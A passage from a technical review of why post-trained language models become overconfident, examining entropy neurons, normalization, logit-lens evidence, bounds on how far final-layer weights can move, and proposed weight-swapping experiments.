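The altered model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, a drop that would take a scale factor of about 1.4 under the same constant-ratio assumption as before. ECE rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. (The published value for the original model is 0.0019, but the confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) The loss of the entropy neurons probably contributed, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that it doesn't explain the whole increase. Other parts of the network also had to process inputs whose size now varied more.

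Normalization also limits extreme confidence by giving the normalized vector a fixed length, so that γ and W_U set a ceiling on every logit. The version of GPT-2 XL without normalization had no such ceiling. Its average loss on one large text collection was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median losses were nearly equal. The difference in averages came from a very small number of passages on which the model was hugely overconfident.

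As a control, Baroni and colleagues gave another copy of GPT-2 Medium the same amount of fine-tuning but left its normalization alone. Its top three entropy neurons were the same as the original model's, but fixing their activations had a much smaller effect on the loss. So 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning were enough to weaken these neurons. The researchers think their particular training settings were responsible, so post-training need not do the same.

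### Entropy neurons in base and chat models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of entropy neurons before and after post-training. They examined Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, including SFT-only versions of the last two. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors in each model, they chose the ten whose direct effect was most even across the logits.

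Each base model shared eight to ten of these ten neurons with its post-trained versions. Du and colleagues also computed a ratio for each shared neuron from the length of its vector and the unevenness of its effect. The average difference in this ratio between base and post-trained models was at most 2% of its typical value. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

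That conclusion is too strong, because Du and colleagues compared only weights. A neuron's effect on x is its output vector multiplied by its activation, and the activation depends on everything earlier in the network. Stolfo and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 Small by disabling three attention heads, which are components that copy information between positions. The entropy neuron that normally responds to repetition then became almost as inactive on repeated text as it is on text without repetition. None of its own weights had changed, so a comparison of weights would have found no difference.

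In the control model of Baroni and colleagues, the entropy neurons kept their places in the ranking but lost much of their effect, which strengthens the same objection. A large overlap may also not be specific to entropy neurons, because post-training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a list of ten neurons chosen by almost any property of their weights would probably stay much the same.

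The measure of unevenness has a further limitation. For a neuron with output vector w, it is the variance over all tokens i of

(W_U,i · w) / (‖W_U,i‖ ‖w‖)

where W_U,i is the row for token i and the double bars mean length. Each of these values is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's vector and a token's row, and cosines don't depend on length. If post-training had multiplied all of W_U by 2.5 and changed nothing else, every logit would be 2.5 times as large, but this comparison would find ten shared neurons out of ten and a difference of exactly zero.

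The method may have picked the wrong neurons in some models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than other neurons, unlike those in GPT-2. Keeping only the quarter of neurons with the longest output vectors could therefore exclude them. That study selected neurons by how much of their output lies in directions that W_U maps close to zero, a criterion closer to how entropy neurons work.

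Du and colleagues do show that post-training didn't replace the neurons they selected or greatly alter those neurons' output vectors. To find out whether entropy neurons contribute to overconfidence, researchers would need to run the base and chat models on identical text and compare the neurons' activations. They could then set the chat model's entropy neurons to the base model's activations and measure how much of the extra confidence disappears.

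### Late layers and the leading token

Late layers can also increase confidence by moving x towards the row of W_U that belongs to the leading token. This raises one logit instead of multiplying them all, but the two effects can look similar. In the earlier example of Australian cities, both changes below widen Canberra's lead over Sydney from 2 to 5.

| | Logits for Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | Probability of Canberra | Sydney's odds against Melbourne | Probabilities after dividing the logits by 2.5 |
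|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 2.7 | Not applied |
| All logits multiplied by 2.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 0.993 | 12.2 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| Only Canberra's logit raised | 7, 2, 1 | 0.991 | 2.7 | 0.816, 0.110, 0.074 |

A temperature of 2.5 brings Canberra's probability close to its original value in both cases, so a calibration test on the top answer would hardly distinguish them. The odds between the two runners-up do. A change of scale widens the gap between them, while a push towards the leading token doesn't. (In a real network the push would also lengthen x a little, which would slightly narrow that gap.)

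Huang and colleagues, whose counts of near-certain errors showed how much confidence rises after post-training, also looked at where in the network large margins form. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and W_U to the internal vector after each layer, as if the model stopped there. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the margin between the top two tokens stayed below about 0.3 through layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within three layers.

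They conclude that overconfidence emerges in the last 15% of layers. But for both the base model and the chat model, they chose only answers, right or wrong, whose final confidence was at least 0.95. Such answers must end with large margins, and the main text describes the same late surge in all the groups. The plot may therefore show how Mistral forms any confident answer, and it doesn't show what post-training changed.

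The appendix is inconsistent with this. It states that margins stay modest in base models and rise steeply only in chat models. It also reports that the chat model's entropy at layer 16 was already 2.72 standard deviations lower than the base model's. If that is right, post-training changed the predictions halfway through the network, long before the final surge.

The lens is another source of uncertainty. An early layer may represent the answer in a form that W_U can't yet decode, so a small margin doesn't prove that the model hasn't computed the answer. The appendix's formula for the lens also omits the normalization. If the researchers computed the margins that way, the margins could grow in late layers simply because the norm of x increases.

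The readings could still help locate a change of scale. If post-training had only multiplied γ or W_U by α, the lens would show margins α times as large at every layer, and the same token would rank first at each layer in both models. For any given question, the final answer would therefore reach first place and stay there from the same layer in both models.

| Model | Layers | Base, right answers | Base, wrong answers | Chat, right answers | Chat, wrong answers |
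|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 35.3 |

The table gives the average layer at which this happened. In Mistral the base and chat models hardly differ, but in Qwen the chat model's answer settled three to four layers later. This suggests a change inside the network and not just in its last step, but the evidence is weak because the base and chat models were tested on different selections of questions, and only 50 wrong answers from Qwen's base model qualified. A better experiment would run both models on all the questions, with no confidence threshold, and compare the margins layer by layer.

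Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on Mistral's internal vectors to tell right answers from confident errors. After ten epochs of DPO, the AUROC went from 0.781 to 0.786 at layer 24 and from 0.809 to 0.804 at layer 31. The training had made the model's stated probabilities much less reliable, but the information needed to judge its answers was still present just before the last layer. This is equally consistent with a change of scale and with a late push towards the leading token.

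*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) points to similar depths for the confidence that models state. It asked two small chat models to rate their confidence from 0 to 99 and traced the ratings to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Shifting the activations of ten components in Qwen2.5-3B reduced the ECE of its ratings on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111. This is a different kind of overconfidence, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can't make "90" more likely than "30" if it wasn't already. The study also didn't test base models, so the components could have worked this way before post-training.

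### How far the final weights could move

None of these studies reports how much γ or the overall size of W_U differs between a base model and its chat version. Anyone with both sets of weights could measure this without running either model. Because only the product of the two matters, the first step is to multiply each column of W_U by the matching entry of γ, which gives a single matrix M for each model. The next is to subtract the average row from every row, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The best-fitting scale factor is then

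α = Σ (M_base × M_chat) / Σ (M_base)²

with both sums over all the entries. If the last step caused a strict scale shift, α would be well above 1 and M_chat would equal α · M_base almost exactly. If α is close to 1, the extra confidence must come mainly from x or from uneven changes to M.

A rough calculation suggests that γ can't have grown much. Most developers train with Adam or a close variant, which usually keeps each weight's step no larger than about the learning rate. Any one weight can therefore move by at most about the learning rate times the number of steps. The table uses ordinary values for full fine-tuning, assuming a typical gain of 1 and a typical W_U entry of 0.02.

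| Example of training | Learning rate | Steps | Furthest a weight can move | Largest factor for γ | Largest factor for W_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Short SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 1,500 | 0.015 | 1.015 | 1.75 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.05 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10⁻⁶ | 200 | 0.0002 | 1.0002 | 1.01 |

Multiplying the logits by 2.5 would require a gain of 1 to rise to 2.5. That change of 1.5 is 15 times the limit even for the long SFT run. In practice, weights move much less than the limit because successive steps partly cancel and the learning rate usually falls during training. Gains that start far below 1 could grow by a larger factor, so the starting values need checking. Very small changes can also be lost when a model is stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 in that format is about 1.008, so a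 gain that moved from 1 to 1.001 would still be stored as 1.

The limit leaves more room for W_U to grow, because its entries are small. A long SFT run could in principle multiply the whole matrix by 2.5, but each entry would have to move in proportion to its own size, and nothing in cross-entropy training requires that. In the DPO and reinforcement learning examples, W_U couldn't grow by more than about 5% either, even though several studies found large increases in confidence at these stages.

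Tiny weight changes can still have large effects on the logits when many weights change together. If 4,096 weights feed into one output, each receives an input of size 1, and each moves by 0.0001 so that their effects add up, the output changes by 0.41. The layers that produce x contain billions of weights whose changes can add up like this from layer to layer, whereas each entry of γ affects only one entry of the vector. Post-training can therefore change the direction of x much more easily than it can enlarge γ, and changes in direction usually depend on the text.

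Adapter training could test this reasoning. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, usually in the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. If γ and W_U stay frozen, changes to them can't cause any new overconfidence. If a base model trained this way with DPO still became overconfident, and a single temperature corrected it as well as it corrects ordinary chat models, that would show that temperature scaling can succeed without any change in the scale of the final weights.

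### Exchanging the final parts

Researchers could measure the contribution of the last step by putting the base model's γ and W_U into the chat model. They would run the chat model on some text, save x at each position, and compute the logits from x twice, once with each model's γ and W_U. Since x is the same both times, any difference in the logits must come from γ and W_U.

In a plot of the log-odds from the chat model's final parts against those from the base model's, the slope would be the factor that the final parts contributed. A slope of 1 would mean that they had no effect on the scale. Wide scatter around the line would mean that post-training had changed W_U differently for different tokens. Repeating the exchange on the base model's x would show whether the result depends on which model produced x.

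Chat models use special tokens to mark the end of a turn. These tokens may never have appeared in the base model's training data, so its unembedding rows for them could be meaningless. Leaving these tokens out of both sets of logits avoids the problem, as does comparing only the answer letters.

If the slope is near 1, the next step is to separate the effect of unread length from a push towards the leading token. For this, both models have to process identical text. Let s_base and s_chat be the unread shares of the squared length of x. If the readable part keeps its direction, the change in its share multiplies the logits by

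√((1 − s_chat) / (1 − s_base)).

For instance, a fall in the unread share from 84% to 50% would multiply the logits by about 1.8. Computing this factor separately for opening words, factual answers and ordinary prose would show whether it differs among them. Any further increase in the logit gap between the top two tokens would have to come from a change in the direction of the readable part, such as a shift towards the leading token.
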